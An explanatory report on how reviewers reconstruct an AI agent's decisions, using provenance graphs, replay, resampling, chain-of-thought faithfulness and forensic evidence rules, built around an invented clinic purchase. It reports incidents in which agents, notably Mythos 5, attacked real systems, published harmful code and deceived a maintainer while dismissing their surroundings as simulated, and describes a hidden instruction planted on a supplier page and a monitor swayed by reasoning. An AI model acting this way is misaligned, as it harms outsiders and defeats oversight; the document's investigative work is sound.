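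A log can also be incomplete and still replay. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found that an early version of NovaFabric had recorded no network calls, file changes or human approvals in any real run, although the recording had appeared to succeed. After repairs, the records held on average about 65% of the kinds of evidence each test run required, partly because the recorder had no way to capture the rest. If the clinic's manager had approved the order by phone, the replay would run without any trace of the call. It would also omit a third supplier whose page the agent never opened, even if that supplier sold the same filters for €25.

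## Which information and instructions led to the action?

A replay can't show where the model's choice of B came from, but a reviewer can find out by tracing the order back through the earlier steps, pages and instructions. A record of those links is called provenance.

### The purchase as a graph

*PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium standard, provides a common vocabulary for provenance. Entities are things such as files, web pages and orders. Activities, such as loading a page, use entities and produce new ones. In this vocabulary, "agents" are the people, organisations and software that bear some responsibility for what happened, and most of them aren't AI agents.

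Because web pages change, W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) treats each version of a page as a separate entity. A's page on 3 March and A's page in May are therefore two entities, and the order can lead back only to the first. Links in a PROV graph point from later things to earlier ones, which suits a reviewer who starts from the result. Part of the graph for the filter purchase would look like this:

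| From | Back to | Type of link |
|---|---|---|
| Order for 40 filters | "Place order" step | Generation |
| "Place order" step | Model's fourth reply | Usage |
| Model's fourth reply | Fourth model call | Generation |
| Fourth model call | Instructions, stock count, A's page, B's page | Usage |
| A's page on 3 March | Supplier A | Attribution |
| "Place order" step | The clinic's AI agent | Association |
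| The clinic's AI agent | The clinic | Delegation |

An entity can't affect an activity before the activity starts using it, so the graph can rule out some explanations. If the agent first read about B's fast delivery at 10:20, that can't be why it ordered from B at 10:14. But usage doesn't prove influence. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. W3C uses "derivation" only for real influence, and leaves it to others to determine when that occurred.

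*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended this vocabulary to AI agents' tools, prompts, model calls and responses. One intended use was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of different settings for the next one, and an AI agent picks a setting. Each choice affects the next, so one mistake could spread through the rest of the print. An engineer could follow the graph back from a bad choice to the prompt and sensor data behind it, then forward to the layers it affected. Similarly, if A's stock notice was false, the clinic could look for other orders that followed from it. Souza and colleagues demonstrated this kind of tracing on an imitation of the printing process, but didn't measure how often it finds the true source of an error.

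### Walking backwards from the harm

People who investigate computer break-ins have worked backward through logs for two decades. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for investigating AI agents, traces the method to BackTracker, a tool from 2003. BackTracker logs events in which one program or file affects another. The investigator gives it a starting point, such as a file that someone has tampered with, and it builds a graph of what led there by reading the log from end to beginning. When it finds an event that affected something already in the graph, early enough to have influenced the starting point, it adds the source of that event. It then looks for earlier events that affected the source.

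BackTracker's developers tested it on a computer they had left open to attackers as bait. One day's log contained 155,344 objects, such as programs and files, and about 1.2 million events. Tracing back from an altered login program narrowed this to 5,281 objects, and leaving out routine files and minor helper programs narrowed it to 24. Those 24 showed that an intruder had entered through the web server and downloaded a malicious program, which one of the developers later noticed and, out of curiosity, ran. Such filtering can hide part of an attack, because a file that looks routine may be a link in it.

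### Programs that seem to depend on everything

Tracing backwards works less well with programs that run for a long time. BackTracker treats a running program as a single object, so anything the program writes appears to depend on everything it has read so far. Investigators call this dependency explosion.

*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, by Lee, Zhang and Xu, describes a user who visited 11 websites and received 14 emails in 29 minutes. One email contained a link to a malicious page, from which the Firefox browser downloaded a harmful file. An ordinary log led from the file back to Firefox, and from there to more than 200 connections, any of which could have been the source. Timing didn't identify the right one, because Firefox had been active on 21 harmless connections between opening the malicious page and saving the file.

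Lee and colleagues' solution was a 2013 tool called BEEP. Long-running programs usually work in a loop: they wait for an event, such as a click or a new email, handle it, and wait for the next. All 94 programs the researchers examined had such a loop. BEEP treats each pass through the loop as a separate unit with its own inputs and outputs. One unit may leave work for another, as when Firefox queues a file to save later, so BEEP also logs the data that units pass to each other through memory.

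In the Firefox example, BEEP cut the graph from 354 links to 23 and still led back to the right email. An earlier method, which split programs' activity at each network read, left 145 links but lost the one to the email, so a smaller graph isn't always better. Across three simulated attacks, BEEP's graphs were about 41 times smaller on average than those from an ordinary log. BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4% and used 12% more log space.

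BEEP has to find the loops from practice runs, which may not execute every part of a program. *MPI* describes a later method that uses labels in the program's code to mark where each task begins and ends. It needs no practice runs, and it produced cleaner graphs than BEEP with less overhead.

### Why a language model brings the problem back

Dividing an AI agent's run into steps doesn't separate the influences within a single model call, because everything in the call enters the same calculation. The steps are easy to identify, since the scaffold runs in a loop, but each call usually includes the whole conversation so far. The fourth call therefore contained the clinic's instructions, the stock count and both suppliers' pages.

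The number of possible links between steps grows quickly as a run gets longer. Suppose a run has 50 steps, each step adds one result to the context, and nothing is removed. If each step could depend on any earlier result, there are 1,225 possible links. If each could depend only on the result just before it, there would be 49. Sardianos and colleagues consider this explosion more severe than the one BEEP dealt with, because every word in the context could have influenced everything the model did afterwards.

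A log therefore shows what information was available to the model, but not which of it the model used. Suppose the context contained A's "out of stock" notice, a stored note that A delivers late, and a hidden instruction on B's page to prefer B. Each could explain the order, and the graph would link all three to the order in the same way.

Sardianos and colleagues suggest dividing the context by source, so that A's page is one unit and the stock count another. Software would then estimate which units mattered by comparing their wording with the output or, if it has access to the model's internals, by measuring how much weight the model gave them. These estimates can mislead, because the order mentions B and €31, so comparing the wording would point to B's page even if A's notice was the real reason. Sardianos and colleagues would use the estimates only to decide which units to test first.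 To test a unit, they would remove it and run the model again.

It also helps to label each link with how it is known, because a reviewer could otherwise easily give every link equal weight. *auditable*, an open-source project, sorts links into observed, declared and inferred. In the clinic's case, an observed link could be a recorder's log of A's page entering the context. A declared link might be the reason given in the model's output for choosing B, that A was out of stock. Software might infer a link because the order and B's page share the same price.

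The project builds on a method called GRADE, which researchers tested on failed runs by teams of agents. Using only which steps ran and in what order, GRADE ranked the faulty step in its top three 61% of the time, compared with 52% for guessing from the step's position. It's less clear how much the links between steps and the information they relied on would add.

### Influence that good evidence hides

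*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the stated source of a piece of information affects which action a model chooses. Five openly available models were given 450 tasks in which they had to choose their next action. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether a claim in the context was marked as coming from a trusted or an untrusted source. Changing the mark changed the model's choice in 1.7% of cases when the claim supported the right choice, and in 5.4% when it supported a wrong one.

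Most of the changes in the second group were improvements. Marking a misleading claim as untrusted turned 4.0% of choices from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong. But the models didn't completely ignore untrusted claims. They made errors 6.7% of the time without the misleading claim and 9.5% of the time when it was present but marked as untrusted.

Some information affected the choice only when better evidence was missing. In one task, a customer authorised two bags, but an old stored preference was for four. A small model, Qwen3-4B, chose two. When Liao and colleagues removed the customer's authorisation, the model chose four, and when they also removed the old preference, it chose two again. In 2.4% of comparisons, outdated or unauthorised information led to a wrong choice only after a piece of good evidence was removed. The researchers deliberately filled the tasks with conflicting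 information, so none of these rates measures how often such errors happen in everyday use.

The clinic's agent could have the same weakness. When A's page clearly shows "out of stock", a stored note that A delivers late may make no difference to the order. But the next time A's page fails to load, the note could determine the order. A reviewer who checks only whether the note changed the order on 3 March would miss this.

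### Where the items in the context came from

Many agents search a collection of documents and copy the best-matching passages into the context. The graph should link each passage to the search that found it and to the version of the document it came from. Suppose the agent looked up the clinic's list of approved suppliers and received a page from 2024, although the clinic had since removed B. The model would have followed the list correctly, and the fault would lie with the search or with whoever left the old list in the collection.

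Stored memories need even more background. *Always-On Agents* proposes that each memory should include, besides its content, who authorised it, which users and tasks it applies to, where it came from, which decisions it has affected, and whether it is evidence, a preference or a rule. Most memory systems explicitly represent only the content. If the clinic's agent has a note that reads "A delivers late" with no source, the reviewer can't tell from the note whether it came from a late delivery, a remark by the manager or B's website.

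Researchers have paid much more attention to making memory useful than to making it traceable. Of the 435 works in the survey, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 88 with auditing, and only 27 with undoing the effects of stored information. Particular effort went into finding work on oversight and recovery, so the search method probably doesn't explain the imbalance.

Summaries cause two problems. When a scaffold compacts a long conversation, it turns everything in the context into one summary, so every later decision traces back to that summary and, through it, to everything the agent had read before. The summary may also leave out sources. "B's website says A often delivers late" could become "A often delivers late", and the model would then treat a competitor's advertising as established fact. To catch this, Sardianos and colleagues propose raising an alert whenever information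 from an untrusted source enters an agent's memory without a record that someone checked it.

A summary can also preserve information that someone has since deleted. If an employee removed the note about A's deliveries in April, an older summary might still contain it. That would help the reviewer, but the agent could also keep using the note after the clinic thought it was gone.

### Links make evidence easier to find

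A complete set of files can be hard to use if nothing shows how they fit together. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliable Before Profitable* with QuantHarness, their system for agents that develop trading strategies. It saves the information given to the agent at each stage, the results of its tool calls, and drafts that later failed a check, along with the links between them. The researchers asked a language model to act as auditor and find specific evidence in 44 run records. The model had to give the exact location and matching hash, and had the same limit on lookups each time. The researchers also tried to replay the checks and the decision to accept or reject each strategy.

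| What was available | Requested evidence found | Decisions replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Linked files, organised by stage | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files, unorganised | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

More than half of the requested evidence was out of the auditor's reach, even though the files containing it were there. But finding a known piece of evidence is easier than working out why an agent made a decision, and the links don't prove that the evidence affected the outcome. A person could audit a purchase with nine log entries without links, but they matter much more in a run with hundreds.

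### Who authorised the order?

The stock notice may explain why B looked like the right supplier, but it can't authorise the agent to spend the clinic's money. The reviewer needs to trace that authority separately, from the order through the agent to a person entitled to approve it. In PROV, this chain is a series of delegation links, and W3C specifies that whoever delegates a task keeps some responsibility for the result. For each link, the reviewer needs to know what the permission covered and whether it was still valid at 10:14.

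*Always-On Agents* argues that an agent's authority may narrow over time but should never widen again without anyone noticing. For example, once the manager has withdrawn permission for large orders, a stored note of the earlier approval can't justify one. Authority can also grow by habit. If the manager replies "fine, go ahead" to ten small orders, the agent might store this as a preference for not being asked, and then place a large order without checking.

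Authority received the least attention of the six properties of stored information that the survey examined, with 72 of the 435 works addressing it. According to Sardianos and colleagues, no identity standard in production use traces an agent's authorisation back to the person who originally gave it.

Different parts of an order may need different authority. Liao and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to email a contract. An outdated address in its memory is irrelevant to whether the agent should send the email, but it conflicts with the correct recipient's address. In the clinic's case, the agent can properly rely on the suppliers' pages for which supplier has stock and at what price, but not for how many filters the clinic needs or how much it may spend. Checking each part separately also reveals that the simplified log of the purchase doesn't show where the number 40 came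 from. The clinic's instructions may have set a usual order size, or the model may have chosen the number.

Text from a web page can also be mistaken for a command. "Always order from B" is an instruction if the manager wrote it and advertising if it appears on B's page, but the words in the context are the same, so the reviewer has to know where the sentence came from. Sardianos and colleagues want the recording software, rather than the agent, to give each passage an unchangeable label as it arrives. *PROVISO* (2026) uses similar labels while the agent is running. It adds a component that checks a model's proposed action before the agent carries it out and treats a sentence from the user differently from an identical sentence returned by a tool.

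Labels don't guarantee that the model will follow them. When Liao and colleagues added an explicit rule about which sources could determine an action, errors caused by misleading claims from untrusted sources fell from 14.9% to 9.5%, but one of the five models didn't improve.

A hidden instruction on B's page would show that B, or someone with access to its site, tried to influence the agent. It wouldn't show that the attempt worked, because A's "out of stock" notice would have led to the same order. The evidence that it worked would be much stronger if A's page had shown plenty of filters in stock at €28, since nothing legitimate in the context would then explain why the agent paid more. If the context contains both the notice and the hidden instruction, the reviewer would have to run the model again without the hidden text to see whether it still chose B.

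## Can the agent's stated reasons be trusted?

The transcript may already contain the model's explanation. Suppose that just before ordering from B, the model wrote "A is out of stock, so I'll use B", and didn't mention the hidden instruction on B's page. This chain of thought is the most direct record of the agent's reasons that a reviewer will have. The model wrote it on 3 March, before anyone had complained, with the same pages in its context as when it placed the order. That reasoning then became part of the input that produced the order. If the clinic asks the model for an explanation in May, the request itself will indicate that someone has questioned the purchase, and this could affect the answer.

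But the rest of the context also influenced the order, including any parts the model didn't mention. The hidden instruction could have led the model to favor B, and the model could then have written a plausible argument for a choice it was going to make anyway.

### Reasons the model leaves out

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reveals what actually led to the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. If a model switched to that option when the hint was added, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

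At rates like these, reasoning that doesn't mention the hidden instruction is only weak evidence that the instruction had no effect. Suppose the reviewer initially sees a 20% chance that the instruction caused the clinic's order, and expects that the model would mention it 25% of the time if it had. Finding no mention lowers the chance only to about 16%. The clinic's agent may be more or less open than those two models, which are now old and were tested on quiz questions rather than on choosing a supplier.

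Reviewers lose more information when a provider releases only a summary of the agent's reasoning, written by a second model. Researchers at UK AISI encountered this problem when they re-ran an incident from July 2026. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 15% and 45% of the summarised transcripts, depending on the model, contained text refusing to continue the task. The researchers think the summarising model wrote these refusals, not the agent. A reviewer with only the summaries could have concluded that the agent had objected to its task but continued anyway. The researchers used the full text for their analysis of the reasoning.

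A summary can also leave out the model's doubts. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that a website's defences smelled "like the REAL internet". At its next action, it reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then decided that it was probably in a simulation. A summary that kept only this conclusion would hide that the model had raised the right question and dropped it.

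### An incident nobody could restage

That remark comes from one of the transcripts in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Anthropic had given several Claude models security exercises against fictional companies and told them they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the agent got into a company's database with login details leaked by one of them.

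Nobody could restage this because the systems belonged to other people, the library had removed the code within an hour, and a second live attempt could have done more harm. But Anthropic had the stored transcript and could still run the model.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning regularly described the real internet as a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after comparing the written reasoning with the evidence in the transcript and with the model's behaviour when that evidence changed. It said it should have avoided strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

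The first step was still to read the model's reasoning. In 72% of the actions Anthropic analysed, Mythos 5 described the result of its tool call as part of the simulation, and in 27% it didn't address whether the result was real. It clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1%.

Anthropic then showed each tool result, without the rest of the transcript, to separate copies of the same model and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. So the model could recognise the signs of a real system, and something in the context of the run had changed how it interpreted them.

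The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic asked the copies a direct question, while the agent was busy with its task and often had no reason to comment. That can't explain most of the gap, though, since the agent took a position in about 73% of cases and almost always took the same one. A better objection is that the agent had evidence the copies lacked, because its instructions said there was no internet access. It was reasonable at first for the agent to lean towards believing it was in a simulation, but this became less reasonable with every result that the instructions couldn't explain.

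The same test gave a smaller gap for another model in the assessment, an internal research model that had spent a long stretch considering whether its internet was real. At the time, it judged 31% of the evidence from that stretch to be real, while a separate copy judged 66% to be. This comparison is fairer than the one for Mythos 5 because the model was considering the question throughout.

The clinic could try this by showing a copy of the model only A's page. If the copy reports that the filters are in stock, but the agent wrote in its March reasoning that they were sold out, something else in the context probably affected how the agent read the page.

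### Interrupting a stored run

A reviewer can also cut a transcript off at some step, add a question as if a person had interrupted, and let the model answer. Anthropic did this at many points in the Mythos 5 transcript, asking whether the agent's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the agent committed to its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero by the time the agent published the code.

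The agent had not found better evidence of a simulation in the meantime, so the trend suggests that its own earlier steps were shaping its answers. When the scaffold compacted the context for the second time, late in the run, the figure jumped back to about 40%. That jump would be unlikely if the model were simply reporting a settled belief.

The model's answers also depended on the stated audience. When Anthropic described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, it took back the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated. In 7%, it stopped or cut back its actions.

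The wording of a question can determine the agent's answer. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had attacked a real company with a name very similar to its fictional target's. When asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When then asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover one. A reviewer could conclude that the model had acted in good faith or that it had known better, depending on which set of answers they read. The second question introduced a problem that the model had hardly considered during the run, so the answer is poor evidence of what led to the attack.

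The model also has no memory of choosing B beyond what is in the transcript. If the clinic asks why it chose B, the model can read the March context and produce a plausible reason, much as someone who had never seen the order could.

### Changing the evidence

Resampling tests the model's stated reasons without relying on its own explanation. The reviewer edits the transcript, reruns the model from the edit, usually many times, and compares what it does with and without the change. If the model bought from seller B because seller A was out of stock, changing A's notice to "in stock" should make it buy from A instead.

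*Causal Agent Replay* found that commercial models don't reliably repeat a reply, so the reviewer has to compare rates over repeated runs rather than single replies. To test whether the hidden instruction led the model to write "A is out of stock, so I'll use B", the reviewer also has to cut the transcript before that sentence. If the sentence is left in, the model will probably follow it.

Anthropic's experiments show that written reasoning can strongly affect a model's later actions. The internal research model had eventually recognised that the company it was attacking was real, and stopped. When Anthropic re-ran the model from that point for up to ten actions, the model backed off in only 5.5% of attempts. It backed off in every attempt when Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and in none when the statement said the environment was simulated.

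If Mythos 5 went ahead because it believed it was in a simulation, evidence that its surroundings were real should have made it less likely to proceed. Anthropic added such evidence at two points before the harmful upload. At the one where the agent was about to commit to the upload, the share of runs in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. In one run it wrote that the target looked real, or was "a very complete simulation", and that it was proceeding anyway.

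After Anthropic added a line to a tool result stating that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica, the agent no longer attempted the upload by its original route in any run. In 22% of runs, however, it looked for a simulated way to do it.

These results suggest that the agent went ahead as long as any chance of a simulation remained. If its talk of a simulation had been an excuse with no effect on its actions, the outright statement shouldn't have worked either. Going ahead on any chance of a simulation is a different and worse reason than the one Anthropic gave in July. Because strangers' systems were at stake, even a small chance that they were real made the upload unjustified, and the evidence in the agent's context pointed to a much larger chance. A reviewer can reach that verdict without settling what the model believed.

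Resampling supported Opus 4.7's stated reason by showing that its behaviour depended on permission, as that reason had implied. The model had written that its target was a real company but part of the exercise. In the unedited transcript, it went on to access or attack the company's system in about 69% of runs. Adding a record showing that the company was years old barely changed the rate (67%). A banner saying that access wasn't permitted cut it to 23%, mostly read-only access, and an operator's note prohibiting access cut it to zero.

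### What twenty resamples can show

Suppose the clinic's reviewer removes the hidden instruction from B's page, resamples 20 times, and finds that the model orders from B in 14 runs and asks a staff member in the other six. The observed rate is 70%, but another 20 runs would probably give a different figure.

The usual measure of this sampling error is the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of runs. Here it is √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 10 percentage points. Going two standard errors either way gives a range of roughly 50% to 90%. The Wilson interval, a refinement that works better with few runs, gives these 95% ranges:

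| Runs that ordered from B | Observed rate | Plausible underlying rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48–85% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70–97% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84–100% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60–78% |

Even if the model placed an order in 20 trials out of 20, it might still do something else about one time in six. The March order could have been one of the rarer results.

Comparing two versions is even harder. If the model orders from B in 18 of 20 runs with the hidden instruction and 14 of 20 without it, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 24 points, so the instruction might have had a large effect or none. If the true rates were 90% and 70%, the reviewer would need about 60 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

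A result of 20 out of 20 without the instruction would show that the model didn't need it, but wouldn't prove that the instruction played no part in March. To learn whether the instruction was enough by itself, the reviewer would have to restore it and change A's notice to "in stock".

More runs reduce sampling error but don't correct a badly edited transcript. Runs from the same point also provide evidence mostly about that point. Anthropic reports that repeated answers to its follow-up questions at the same action were so similar that collecting more would have added little precision.

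The 5.5% figure for the internal research model is consistent with very different behaviour over a longer run. If the model had a fresh 5.5% chance of backing off in every ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of doing so within 100. If instead the same features of the transcript kept leading it to continue, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

### Reading the model's activations

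Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Anthropic used two tools to interpret them. A natural language autoencoder describes a set of activations in a paragraph of text, and the template lens measures how closely activations resemble those that typically come before a given word.

In the Mythos 5 run, 234 actions explicitly referred to a simulation. For 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. The template lens found signs of uncertainty, such as "probably" and "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, slightly more than the 8.2% in comparable text.

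Both results are consistent with the model being less sure than its reasoning suggested, but neither is strong evidence. The autoencoder can invent things, and the lens gives only a score for a single word. Descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing" appeared repeatedly in 4% of answers to follow-up questions. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the tool may only have described the text.

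Anthropic treats this evidence as inconclusive and says it trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience with them. That trust is less odd than it may seem after July, because the assessment's main findings come from comparing the reasoning with the other evidence. Its case against Mythos 5 would hold without the activations. Only someone with a model's weights can read its activations, so the clinic couldn't use them unless its agent runs on an open model.

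### The Institute's replays

UK AISI had its own incident with Mythos 5 that July, during a security exercise in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. In the worst run, the agent tried to get harmful code into a real software project and deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. In August, UK AISI's *Incident Report* was more careful than Anthropic's statement of a few days earlier, saying that UK AISI couldn't yet be certain how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

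For the October study, Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary that the scaffold produces when it compacts a long run, rather than the full transcript. They replaced words such as "persona", which the original summary used for real people, with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the code wouldn't help with the exercise. The model either resumed the task, with another model simulating the tool results, or answered a direct question.

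With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued in all 25 runs, which suggests an underlying rate of at least about 87%. After the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs (12%, with a plausible range of 4% to 30%).

None of the versions contained the misleading words, so they can't have been necessary for the attack. Their absence also means that no replay showed the agent exactly what it saw in July, so the rates describe a better-informed agent than the one in the incident.

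The researchers also listed 15 arguments that they considered invalid and counted how often Mythos 5 used each one when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, the model cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers keep such a file. Some arguments were circular. For example, the model argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the person in the way must be part of the exercise. Every invalid argument favoured continuing. Carelessness or limited ability would probably have produced errors in both directions, and less capable Anthropic models made fewer invalid arguments. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they lacked the training details needed to check.

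A reviewer can use this method without running anything. The clinic could list the claims in the agent's reasoning about A and B, check each against the saved pages, and see whether the mistakes all favour the same supplier.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day as the Institute's study and covers the same 43 runs. In nine of them, Mythos 5 had gone beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the agent's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The two teams exchanged findings while they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

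XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. The Institute's researchers say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to training.

In Anthropic's September results, a single blunt statement of fact was enough to turn Mythos 5 away from its original route, while 16 factual clarifications had no effect in the Institute's resamples. The incidents were different, and Anthropic intervened before the agent had committed itself, whereas in the Institute's replays the agent had already begun its attempt on the maintainer. Anthropic's statement was also in the latest tool result, while the Institute's clarifications were in a long summary, where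 the model had to put them together.

### How far the replays can carry a finding

Models simulated the tool results in both sets of multi-step replays, so an agent might have been reacting to mistakes that a real website wouldn't make. Comparing edited and unedited runs helps, because a fault in the simulated results should affect both. The Institute's simulator also reused information from the original transcripts where it could, and Mythos 5 raised the possibility of faked results in only 9% of those runs. The problem is smaller for the clinic if it saved both suppliers' pages, because a reviewer testing the choice between them can stop the replay at the order and needs no simulated results.

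Momentum, the model's tendency to continue what it has started, is harder to remove. A resample that starts partway through a run includes the model's own earlier steps, so it may measure momentum more than the model's reasons. Anthropic tested this by inserting a reminder of which systems the agent was allowed to touch. Mythos 5 stopped at once 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the context, 55% when one of the model's own turns came after it, 45% after two turns, and 40% after three. Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs behind these percentages, but the rate fell with each added turn.

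If a reviewer adds a warning just before the clinic's order and the model obeys it, that doesn't show the model would have obeyed the same warning in its opening instructions. Reviewers should make the edit where the information would really have appeared. The model's tendency to continue its earlier course of action can also be part of the explanation, since the agent in the incident had the same history.

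Anthropic also started the models afresh in a fully simulated setting, so they inherited no earlier steps. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But in all the harmful runs, the models treated at least part of the setting as fake, and this time they were right. A model that acts harmfully in a simulation it has recognized might not do so elsewhere.

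A model that recognises a test may take more risks because it thinks nothing is real, or fewer because it suspects someone is checking its conduct. In a broader set of simulated exercises, the Institute found that Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that someone might be checking its conduct, while newer Anthropic models, which behaved better, suggested this much more often. The researchers excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from their main analysis of the replays because it so often thought its surroundings were simulated. They still advise taking bad conduct in simulations seriously, partly because models also call real settings simulated. They cite OpenAI's finding that this happened in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

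The last weakness is that both teams relied on language models to grade thousands of answers and actions, and Anthropic couldn't check them all by hand. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between versions than in any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict will be too strict with both versions. These comparisons are reliable only if the edit doesn't influence the grader as well as the agent, and written reasoning can influence both. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when the reasoning was removed, but only about 1% when it could read the reasoning, because the talk of a simulation led it to conclude that nothing was wrong.

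But removing the reasoning isn't always better. The same system caught the internal research model's incident only because the model had written about the harm it had caused. A reviewer could therefore read the actions and tool results and note what they seem to show before reading the reasons. The clinic's resamples hardly need a grader, because a line of code can check which supplier each order went to.

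## Can the record itself be trusted?

Replays and resamples start from a stored record, so a forgery in it would affect their results. The clinic keeps its own logs and has a stake in the dispute, and its agent may be able to edit files on the machine that stores them. Before relying on the transcript, a reviewer needs reason to think it is the one the scaffold wrote on 3 March.

### Rules from forensic computing

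People who examine computers for courts have dealt with this problem for decades. The *ACPO Good Practice Guide for Digital Evidence* (Williams, 2012) sets out four principles for British police. Investigators shouldn't change data that a court may later rely on. If they have to open the original, they must be competent to do so and able to explain the effects. They must record everything they do to the evidence, so that an independent examiner could repeat the work and get the same result. The person in charge of the investigation is responsible for making sure these principles are followed.

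Examiners usually make an exact copy of a disk and leave the original alone. Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, advise making a second copy for the analysis, because reading files can change their access times. They also warn against trusting the programs on the machine under examination and against shutting it down before collecting the evidence.

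An agent that is still running is harder to examine than a seized laptop because it may keep rewriting its notes and logs while the examiner works. Brezinski and Killalea recommend cutting off outside sources of change, but warn that some software wipes evidence when it loses its network connection.

Chain of custody is the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it. For the clinic's transcript, it might begin: "On 12 May at 9:20, the office manager exported the file from the agent's machine, recorded its hash, and locked the drive in the safe. The manager gave the drive to the reviewer on 14 May." If the reviewer calculates the same hash on 14 May, the file hasn't changed since the manager recorded the hash.

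These rules are old but still current. Nothing has replaced Brezinski and Killalea's guidelines. NIST's 2006 guide, SP 800-86, divides the work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting, and NIST still lists it as final. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition and preservation of digital evidence* (2012) is the latest edition of the international standard, although the British standards body BSI lists it as under review. The police association behind the four principles disbanded in 2015. A national standards board reviewed the ACPO (2012) guide in 2021 and found it dated but still relevant. Horsman, in *ACPO principles for digital evidence*, asks whether the principles remain wholly valid.

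### What disappears first

Brezinski and Killalea tell investigators to collect the most short-lived evidence first, starting with a computer's processor and memory and leaving disks and archives until later. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose a similar order for AI systems, shown here with examples from the filter purchase:

| Order | Evidence | Example |
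|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the chips running the model | The model's activations |
| 2 | The context assembled for the model | Instructions, stock count, suppliers' pages |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | A's reply to the page request |
| 4 | Memory of the machine running the scaffold | The state of the scaffold at 10:14 |
| 5 | Logs of requests and responses | The provider's copy of the model calls |
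| 6 | Document collections the agent searches | The list of approved suppliers |
| 7 | Saved traces of actions, and the agent's memory | The note that A delivers late |
| 8 | Model weights | The March model |
| 9 | Training data and its history | The provider's training records |

By May the first four are gone unless someone was recording at the time, so the reviewer would start with the logs. The order is only a rough guide, because one company may delete its logs within a day and another may keep them for years. The list also covers only the AI system, so it leaves out A's website. A could change the site at any moment, so the reviewer should save the current page early too.

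The evidence investigators can collect also depends on who they are. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. White-box investigators, usually the model's developer, have its weights and training data. Grey-box investigators have the prompts, logs and tool calls of a deployed system but not the model. The clinic has grey-box access if its supplier shares those files. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. Black-box investigators, such as an outside regulator, see only the system's inputs and outputs.

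Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difference with an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider traces the behaviour with high confidence to corrupted training examples. The firm can show that a suspicious document in its files doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator can show that the assistant behaved harmfully but can't tell why, and learns that the provider has already updated the model.

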